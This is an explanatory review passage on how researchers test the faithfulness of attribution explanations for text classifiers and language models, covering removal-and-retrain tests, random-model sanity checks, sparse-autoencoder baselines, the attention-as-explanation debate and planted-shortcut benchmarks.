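Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this design. The expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores, so halving every score halves that number, even though the scores' ranking and proportions stay the same. A method with a high average score keeps more of the text and so tends to have better soft sufficiency, whether or not it has found the right words.

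The effect is large enough for random scores to beat established methods. On IMDB reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the test kept an average of 80 words with random scores, compared with 17 to 21 with attention and four gradient-based methods. Soft sufficiency was 0.132 for random scores and at most 0.089 for the established methods. Huang and Chan's new method, Grad-ELLM, scored slightly higher than random scores, at 0.138, but the test kept 62 words with it.

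Huang and Chan's correction raises each score to a power α, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average becomes a fixed value π. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 average 0.29. If π is 0.45, then α = 0.5 turns them into 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.45. All methods then keep the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results. The correction preserves the ranking of the scores but changes their proportions. In the example, the first score was nine times the third and is now only three times as large. The corrected test therefore evaluates an adjusted explanation that has lost some of the original's information about relative importance.

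After the correction, random scores had the worst average soft sufficiency on both models that Huang and Chan tested, as they should. But random scores still beat at least two established methods on soft comprehensiveness on each model. Grad-ELLM had the highest average soft comprehensiveness on both models, but on one of them this depended on a single dataset, BoolQ. Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 on BoolQ and below 0.8 on each of the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, both attention and an older method called Value Zeroing had higher averages on that model.

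The correction solves the problem of unequal amounts of text, but not the problem of unnatural inputs. Soft removal still gives the model embeddings of zeros, which did up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token in Hase and colleagues' experiments with BERT.

### Removing parts of the model

The same difficulty arises when researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling the rest of the network to see whether the circuit's components can do the task alone. They have to replace each disabled component's activity with something, such as zero, its average over many texts, or its activity on a different text. Suppose a component outputs 5 for every input, and later parts of the network rely on this constant. Replacing its output with zero may ruin the prediction, which makes the component look essential, while replacing it with the average changes nothing, which makes it look irrelevant. Miller,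 Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the scores of published circuits are very sensitive to such choices. Researchers who report that a circuit reproduces a certain share of the model's performance therefore also need to state which replacement they used.

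## Tests that retrain or adapt the model before removing words

One way to stop incomplete texts from being off-distribution is to train the model on them first. Researchers have either trained a new model for each combination of explanation method and amount of removal, or adapted a model once and used it to test all the methods.

### ROAR

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, took the more expensive route. Their test for image classifiers, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

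1. Train a classifier and compute attribution scores for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further versions of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on each version, five times over, and measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with randomly chosen pixels.

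If the scores identify the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall further than it does with random pixels.

Retraining makes a large difference. Hooker and colleagues tested a classifier that was right 76.68% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but classifiers trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the original classifier was unfamiliar with such images, rather than because information was missing.

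They also tried a deliberately bad ranking on artificial data with 16 features. Only four features were related to the label, and the ranking placed them last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 irrelevant features were gone.

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, all attribution methods, did no better than choosing pixels at random on any of three image datasets. A version of SmoothGrad that squares each gradient before averaging did far better than random, as did a similar method called VarGrad.

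A small fall in accuracy under ROAR doesn't count against an explanation method, however, because the remaining words may carry the same information as the removed ones. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose a classifier relies on "great" and the explanation correctly marks that word. If we mask "great" throughout the data and retrain, the new classifier can learn to use "liked", and accuracy hardly changes. Hooker and colleagues recognised this limitation, though a large fall in accuracy still counts in the method's favour.

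### Recursive ROAR for text

Madsen and colleagues handled redundant words by recomputing the attribution scores after each round of removal. Their test, Recursive ROAR, masks the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, retrains the model, computes new scores with the retrained model, masks another 10%, and continues until every token is masked. In the example, the second model relies on "liked", so a faithful method should now give that word a high score, and the test will remove it. On the artificial data with four informative features, the recursive version matched the ideal order of removal, but ordinary ROAR did not.

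Masking 10% at a time can still leave redundant words in place. On hospital records of patients who might have diabetes, masking about 51 tokens chosen by integrated gradients at once reduced RoBERTa's performance to 65%, while masking ten tokens one at a time, with retraining after each, reduced it to 55%.

To summarise a whole curve in one number, they compare two areas:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the explanation's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance with every token masked)

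RACU stands for "relative area between curves". At a single masking level, if performance is 80% with random masking, 65% with the explanation's tokens masked and 50% with everything masked, the ratio is (80 − 65) / (80 − 50) = 50%. A score of zero means the explanation did no better than random masking overall, and a negative score means it did worse.

They tested two models, RoBERTa and an older recurrent network with an attention layer (an LSTM), on eight datasets. These covered film reviews, hospital records, sentence pairs from SNLI and three artificial question-answering tasks called bAbI. The following scores are averages over five training runs, in percent:

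| Dataset | Attention, LSTM | Gradient, LSTM | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SST film-review sentences | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI task 3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

Integrated gradients were the best of these methods for RoBERTa on SNLI, but worse than random for the LSTM on the same data and for RoBERTa on bAbI task 3. The bAbI score is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −77 to −10. Madsen and colleagues concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so nobody can recommend one method for all text classifiers. They also found that integrated gradients, which took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, were rarely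 worth the extra computation.

Retraining can also give the new model clues that the original text did not contain. For example, if the scores show which words support the correct label, the test may mask "bad" in negative reviews but leave it in positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, had already noted a similar problem with the positions of missing pixels. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

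 Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more.

### The retrained model is a different model

The developer wants to know why one classifier made its prediction, but ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained classifiers. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this and replied that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as mainly an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset. Madsen and colleagues likewise say that their test evaluates a type of model, not a specific trained one. The recursive version is even further from the original model, because every set of scores after the first explains a retrained model.

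ROAR can reward a false explanation. Suppose a classifier could reach 90% accuracy on film reviews from their numerical ratings alone and 95% from their wording alone, but the one we are explaining has learned to use only the ratings. A faithful explanation marks the ratings as important. If we remove them and retrain, the new classifier learns from the wording and reaches 95%. If a false explanation marks the wording instead, removing it and retraining gives 90%. ROAR scores the false explanation higher because removing the words it marked leaves the retrained classifier less accurate.

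Song, Cha and Seo (2023) proved in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an attribution map can get a better ROAR score when all its information about the model is removed. In their construction, only the first of two features determines the label, and the original map marks whichever feature the model relies on. Replacing it with a map that marks the first feature for every model improves the score.

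Song and colleagues then looked for the same effect in trained image classifiers by blurring attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing operation did so in 74, probably because smoothing causes connected regions to be removed. On photographs of birds, retrained accuracy was 71% with a random half of the pixels removed, but 28% with a random rectangle of the same area removed. They did not test text, where blurring has no exact equivalent, but their proof doesn't depend on images.

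### Training once with random masks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid the mismatch by fine-tuning the model on both complete and masked texts. They leave half of each batch complete. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. The model can then handle both kinds of text, so they can remove words in rounds, as in Recursive ROAR, without retraining it.

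A statistical test also checks whether the masked texts are still off-distribution. It compares the model's internal activity on texts masked according to an explanation with its activity on randomly masked validation texts. Passing doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar to the model, but failing suggests that they aren't. The adapted models passed consistently, except on a few datasets at 100% masking, while ordinary fine-tuned models often failed.

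Across 16 classification datasets, the adapted RoBERTa performed as well on complete texts as RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning. Adapting it took about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn two of the bAbI tasks. On SST-2, the plain gradient had a RACU of 40.4%, compared with 26.1% under Recursive ROAR. The two figures come from different models, so the difference doesn't show which test is more accurate.

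Methods that work by masking words scored much higher. Leave-one-out reached 171.3% on SST-2, and a beam search for the most damaging order of removal reached 187.3%. Scores above 100% are possible because these methods separate words that support the label from words that oppose it. Removing only the supporting words can push the model towards the wrong label, so it does worse than it would with no words at all. Like the search by Hase and colleagues, the beam search optimises the same measure the test uses, so its high score is not independent evidence.

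In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) make smaller changes to the model and the inputs. They fine-tune a copy of the model once, with up to 10% of each input randomly removed. To test an explanation, they remove a random half of the tokens it marks, but never more than 10% of the text. For example, if an explanation marks 40 tokens in a 100-token text, they remove 10 instead of 20. They average the loss of accuracy over 50 random draws, and do the same for the unmarked tokens.

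The F-Fidelity paper checks its test by adding increasing amounts of noise to attribution scores from an established method, on the assumption that more noise makes an explanation worse. On one set of image explanations, ROAR ranked the versions in almost exactly the wrong order when it removed the marked pixels (a correlation of 0.99, where −1 would be perfect). F-Fidelity did better, with a correlation of −0.60.

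For text, the fine-tuning made little difference. Zheng and colleagues found that an ordinary removal test already recovered the order almost perfectly for small LSTM and transformer classifiers on SST-2 and BoolQ. They therefore recommend simpler tests for models that tolerate missing words. But they measured this tolerance with at most 10% of the tokens missing, and many removal tests remove far more. Telling a clean explanation from a noisy copy is also easier than choosing between two real methods.

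F-Fidelity takes less computation than ROAR because it uses one fine-tuned copy of the model for every explanation method. Zheng and colleagues compared two methods on a set of small images in 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 seconds with ROAR, which required one retraining per method. The saving grows with each additional method. Stronger masking makes the copy agree less often with the original model, as they found with an image classifier.

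### Testing the deployed model

Basu and Chakraborty's ICE test leaves the model unchanged. They say it tests whether an explanation is faithful to the model as deployed, while F-Fidelity tests whether the explanation would be faithful if the model understood incomplete inputs. They consider the deployed model the relevant one for an audit.

Testing the deployed model, however, brings back the off-distribution problem. A fine-tuned copy might handle incomplete texts better, but it might also start to rely on different words. With the masked fine-tuning of Madsen and colleagues, developers avoid choosing between the deployed model and a copy only if they deploy the adapted model. If a model is already in use, masked fine-tuning produces a different model from the one in use.

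### Large generative models

Nobody appears to have published a test on a large generative model in 2025 or 2026 that uses ROAR, Recursive ROAR, masked fine-tuning of this kind or F-Fidelity. Recent work on such models mostly tests explanations without retraining. Basu and Chakraborty compare explanations with random words. Pramanik and colleagues use soft removal, as do Huang and Chan.

The most obvious obstacle to ROAR is the amount of computation it needs. With ten masking levels and five random seeds, the recursive version requires about 50 training runs for each attribution method on each dataset, plus attribution scores for all the training texts. This is feasible for fine-tuning RoBERTa but not for training a large language model from scratch that many times. Only fine-tuning the large model would take less computation, but the model would keep whatever it had learned from complete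 texts in its original training. Outside researchers also can't retrain a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

Training once avoids most of the computation that repeated retraining requires, but many generative models were never trained with a mask token, and Basu and Chakraborty report that masking makes their outputs degenerate. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding masked text in a further stage of training, or telling a chat model in the prompt that some of the content is redacted. They left this for future work, though they note that Vafa and colleagues applied a similar idea to generative models in 2021. For longer outputs, researchers would also need to replace classification accuracy with a measure of how much the text has changed.

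*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of preparation in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered those changes. For masking, the training must have included masked contexts. Under this definition, accurately predicting the effect of deleting a word from an ordinary model's input would not be enough to make an explanation faithful.

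## Comparisons with random and alternative models

Researchers can also test an explanation by keeping the text fixed and changing the model, the reverse of a removal test. A network with random weights, which classifies reviews no better than chance, can serve as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. Suppose a saliency map for a trained classifier highlights "outstanding" and "7/10" in a film review, and the same method produces the same map for the random network. The map then can't reflect anything the trained classifier learned, however sensible it looks.

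### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, based two tests for image classifiers on this idea. In the weight test, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and computed a new map after each layer. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, because the shuffled labels had no relation to the pictures. They compared the maps from both tests with those of the properly trained network, using correlations between pixel rankings and measures of visual similarity.

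The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomised. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

Adebayo and colleagues' result for integrated gradients depended on whether they kept the signs of the scores. When they did, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they ignored the signs, much of the similarity remained, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network. The outline remained because integrated gradients multiply the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline,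 so the input affects the scores even when the gradients are random. For example, if two pixels have brightness 0.9 and 0.1, the baseline is 0, and the random average gradients are −0.5 and 0.5, the scores are −0.45 and 0.05. Without the signs, the brighter pixel appears nine times as important as the other.

### The same checks on text

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the tests with integrated gradients on a BERT classifier trained on film-review sentences. They randomised the layers from the top down, with ten trials per layer. The median similarity between the new and original scores was close to zero from the first randomised layer onwards, whether or not they multiplied the gradients by the input. Training on shuffled labels also produced clearly different maps.

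They give two reasons why text behaved differently from images. Embeddings have no visible outline that could survive the multiplication, and summing the scores within each embedding lets positive and negative values cancel. The L2 norm that AllenNLP Interpret uses prevents this cancellation, so a token whose embedding is far from the all-zero baseline could score highly even in a random network. The result is therefore reassuring about signed, summed scores but not about AllenNLP Interpret's maps. It is also based on only about ten sentences.

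Kokhlikyan and colleagues also computed infidelity and maximum sensitivity, the two metrics in Captum. Both stayed low or even improved as the researchers randomized the model. An explanation can accurately describe a random network, so a good score on these metrics is no evidence that the explanation is about something the model learned.

### What passing and failing prove

A method that returned the correct scores with every sign reversed would pass the check as easily as the correct method, because its maps would change exactly as much when the weights are randomised. Passing shows that a method depends on the model's weights in some way, but not that its scores are correct. Adebayo and colleagues offer the tests only as checks to run before relying on a method.

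A failure is also hard to interpret because the result depends on the images, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports. When images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Both it and the plain gradient passed. If an image contains only one object, a correct map and an uninformative one may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. A review of three or four words could pose a similar problem.

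### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers have applied the same control to explanations of internal activity. They often judge the features of a sparse autoencoder by whether a language model can describe what activates them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

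A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote descriptions of 100 features per autoencoder, based on texts that activated each feature. It then used each description to judge whether certain tokens in further examples were marked in the right places. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test and perfect judgement scores 1. As a negative control, Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of every embedding, so a word never had the same embedding twice.

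The negative control scored near chance, but in many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models. A random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activity, so an autoencoder can easily find a feature that responds to one word. In one random version of the largest model, one feature responded to "tasks" and another to "small". Such features are easy to describe, but they reflect the input rather than anything the network learned to do with it.

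Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the activity that falls on token *t*, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

which is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token. In the trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones, it was generally lower and did not rise. For the largest model, only the trained version had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The trained model had therefore learned something that the average description score did not register. Earlier studies had also found clearer differences between trained and random networks, in language models with a single layer and in models trained on chess games.

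### Dead salmon and statistical tests

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem and proposes a significance test. Researchers run the whole explanation method on the trained model and on many randomised versions of it, then compute a p-value with the formula that ICE applies to random sets of words. If none of 100 randomised versions scores as well as the trained model, the p-value is (1 + 0) / (100 + 1), or about 0.0099.

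Méloux and colleagues made this comparison for *probes*, simple models trained to read a property, such as sentiment, from a network's internal activity. On 1,000 IMDB texts, probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. A random network preserves a good deal of information about which words are in the text, and the probe can learn that "awful" indicates negative sentiment. The probes' success is therefore not evidence that BERT computed the sentiment, though the result doesn't rule that out.

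Some claims held up in these comparisons. In BERT's middle layers, probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the random versions. To test probes for the latitude and longitude of places, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings of a small Pythia model and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The figure fell to about 38% after the random layers, while the final layers of the trained model did clearly better. Randomising the embeddings as well would have tested a different claim, because the spatial information they contain also comes from training.

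### Random parts in the autoencoder

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained the autoencoder normally. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder, mostly using the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder stores the direction each feature contributes to the rebuilt activity. They fixed the decoder at random values in one baseline and the encoder in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder's directions could move only as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above.

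| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variation in the activity that the autoencoder reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Success at changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The editing task might, for example, require making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. For the accuracy of feature descriptions, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues also tested how well the best single feature could identify a concept such as sentiment. The frozen decoder and the fully trained version both scored 0.70, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Some of the 73,728 features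 will match a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but this is mainly true of the soft-frozen baseline, which is far from random. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, and its encoder can learn freely. The fully frozen baselines were clearly worse at reproducing the activity and at editing. The results do support the narrower conclusion that high scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. On artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

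An explanation that easily beats a random control may still be one of several that fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues show this for circuits with an example much like the capped sum. Two components, A and B, both copy the input X, and either is enough to make the output 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, and so does one containing only B. Intervening on the components one at a time distinguishes them. If X is 1 and we switch off A, the full model still outputs 1, but a circuit containing only A would output 0, so that circuit is incomplete.

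### The dispute over attention

Whether an alternative explanation discredits the original was the central question in a dispute about attention weights. In the models concerned, a recurrent network (an LSTM) reads the text and produces a list of numbers hₜ for each token *t*. An attention layer gives each token a weight αₜ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and the model bases its prediction on the weighted average

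h = Σₜ αₜhₜ

Many researchers displayed the weights as a saliency map and took the tokens with large weights to be responsible for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first compared attention weights with other measures of importance. On IMDB reviews, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. On posts about hockey and baseball, both were about 0.1. The correlation with gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are ground truth, so these figures show that the measures disagree but not which one is wrong.

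Jain and Wallace kept the trained model but replaced its attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. For classification tasks, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", yet both gave the review a score of 0.01 for positive sentiment. They concluded that it is misleading to present "waste" as the reason for the prediction. Different weights did change the output in some cases, such as predicting diabetes from hospital records, where a few words were decisive.

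Such alternatives can exist because an LSTM mixes information from the whole text into every hₜ. If the numbers for "waste" and for "was" would each produce a score of −4, then any division of the weight between them also produces −4:

0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × (−4) = −4

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this was the wrong comparison. Jain and Wallace had found new weights separately for each text, without the layer that normally computes them, so no trained model had produced these weights. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the model outputs a single number, so it is unsurprising that many combinations of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may be *an* explanation without being the only one.

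Their own tests began with a model that had to give every token equal weight. On two sets of news and discussion posts, it did almost as well as ordinary attention (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both, because attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied a great deal between these models, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less striking. (Méloux and colleagues cite work by Zafar and colleagues on text classifiers as further evidence that a new random starting point can radically change explanations.)

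For the most important test, they trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention, by minimising

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on different attention. Finally, they used the weights of both models as fixed guides for a simple network that sees each word without its context. These are the F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, with λ = 0.001:

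| Model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Trained to attend differently | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, ordinary model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
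| Simple network, imitator's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On IMDB, the imitator was as accurate as the original, and its predicted probabilities differed by only 0.022 on average. Yet the distance between their attention weights was 0.615, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. The imitator is a trained model, as Wiegreffe and Pinter required, so this result supports Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it should worry anyone who hopes to read one true explanation from attention. On the diabetes records, an imitator with such different attention was less accurate than the original, although one with a distance of 0.409 matched the original's score of 0.775.

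Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the results for the simple network. It did well with the ordinary model's weights, but on film reviews it did worse with the imitator's weights than with equal ones. They infer that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about the words. That inference is fair, but the test measures whether the weights pick out words that are informative on their own. An LSTM could read "waste", carry the information forward to a later word and attend to that word instead. Its weights would correctly show where the model collected its information, but they would be a poor guide for the simple network, which reads words without context.

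Jain and Wallace's evidence is therefore a reason not to infer from a word's large attention weight that the word itself caused the prediction. It does not show that the original weights misdescribe the original model, because a model that imitates its predictions may work differently, which is the weak point of the model assumption. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the appropriate control is a trained model, and that datasets differ in how much attention can change without affecting accuracy.

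How easily attention can be replaced may also vary between tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes a failed attempt to train imitators with different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention may be harder to replace in those tasks, or the training method may not suit them. The main experiments on both sides used LSTMs with one attention layer, so they provide little direct evidence about current language models, which have many. Gradients are not a safe alternative either, because Wang and colleagues, several of whom also wrote AllenNLP Interpret, showed in 2020 that a model's gradients can be made misleading without changing its predictions.

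## Tests on models whose reasons are known in advance

Researchers can check explanations against a known answer by training a model whose reason they choose in advance. They plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and test whether an explanation method finds it. A saliency map that misses the cue is wrong about the model, even if it scores well on a removal test.

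### Planted words

Explanation methods can rank the same word at opposite extremes. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a BERT classifier judging a film-review sentence that contained the name "eastwood". The L2 norm of the gradient gave that token the highest score in the sentence, LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the classifier was reacting to names couldn't tell which method to believe.

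To find out which methods deserve belief, Bastings and colleagues added invented tokens to the vocabulary and planted three kinds of shortcut:

- *Single token*: the token #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- *Token in context*: #0 and #1 determine the label only if a further special token is also present.
- *Ordered pair*: both tokens are present and their order determines the label, so #0 before #1 means label 0.

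The last two resemble the ratings in IMDB reviews, where "3" reveals nothing unless "out of 10" follows it.

They sampled texts from a real dataset, inserted the shortcut at random positions and labelled each text according to the shortcut, regardless of its content. Adding these examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that the token was neither unusual nor informative by itself.

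They did this for short film-review sentences (SST-2), IMDB reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, and trained BERT and an LSTM on each version. To check that the models used the shortcuts, they tested them on texts that all contained one, and accuracy was at least 99.7%. Models trained on the original data got 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. The models had also learned the normal task, since their accuracy on unmodified texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

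The main measure is precision. If the shortcut has *k* tokens, precision is the share of them among the *k* highest-scoring tokens, averaged over the test set. These are some of the results for SST-2:

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
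| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

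For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient had a precision of at least 0.99 on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Its lowest score was 0.87, for the token in context on IMDB. For the LSTM, it usually found only about half of a two-token shortcut. Gradient × input had perfect precision on single tokens for the LSTM but did poorly for BERT. Even for the same model, a method that succeeded on a simple shortcut could do poorly on a harder one. On IMDB, the precision of gradient × input for the LSTM fell from 1.00 for single tokens to 0.35 for the token in context.

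Small choices in how a method was applied mattered as much as the choice of method. Taking the mean of the numbers in a token's gradient instead of their norm reduced precision for BERT from 0.99 to 0.41, presumably because positive and negative values cancel. For integrated gradients, changing the baseline from padding to the mask token raised precision on BERT's ordered pairs from 0.14 to 0.71, but increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. LIME did better with 1,000 altered copies than with 100, and better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than when it deleted them.

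With a zero baseline, integrated gradients had exactly the same precision as gradient × input for BERT on all nine combinations. This may be because BERT first rescales each embedding to a standard size, so shrinking the embeddings towards zero hardly changes what the rest of the network receives. The gradients along the path from the baseline would then add nothing to the gradient at the input. AllenNLP Interpret also uses a zero baseline but takes the norm of the result, a combination that Bastings and colleagues did not test.

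In a classifier with two labels, the vanilla gradient map, the simplest method in AllenNLP Interpret, ranks tokens in the same order as the method that did best on BERT. The map differentiates the loss instead of the raw output, which multiplies every token's gradient by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. The map has no sign, so it can't show which way a word pushed the prediction, but this defect matters much less to someone looking for a shortcut. However, the evidence comes from one training run per model and from English texts with two labels.

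### Making sure that the model needs the cue

A model may not use a planted cue even if the cue predicts the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, re-examined an earlier test in which the background of a picture always showed whether it contained a dog or a bird, and any attribution to the animal counted as a mistake. They trained a model on the same data and found that it could classify the pictures accurately from either the background or the animal alone, so attribution to the animal was not necessarily a mistake.

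Their solution is to weaken the original evidence. For each example, they keep the label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, then add a cue that matches the new label. Without the cue, no model can expect an accuracy above

max(r, 1 − r)

so a model that clearly exceeds this must be using the cue. At r = 0.5, the original content is useless and the cue should get all the attribution. The correct region has to include every place where a cue could appear, because a model can also learn from a cue's absence. If only positive images have a watermark, an empty corner is a good reason for a negative prediction.

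Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers on pairs of similar bird species with r = 0.5 and one of five cues, such as a watermark or a blur. About 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP, the best of five attribution methods, gave an average of only 69% of the attribution to the cue's region, which covered 40% of the image. A random map would have given it 40%.

In a test on text, researchers assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with an attention layer learned this rule with over 97% accuracy. In the first training run, the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. As in the dispute over attention, the weights may still have shown correctly where the LSTM collected its information, but a developer who read them as the importance of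 words would have missed that the model relied on the articles alone.

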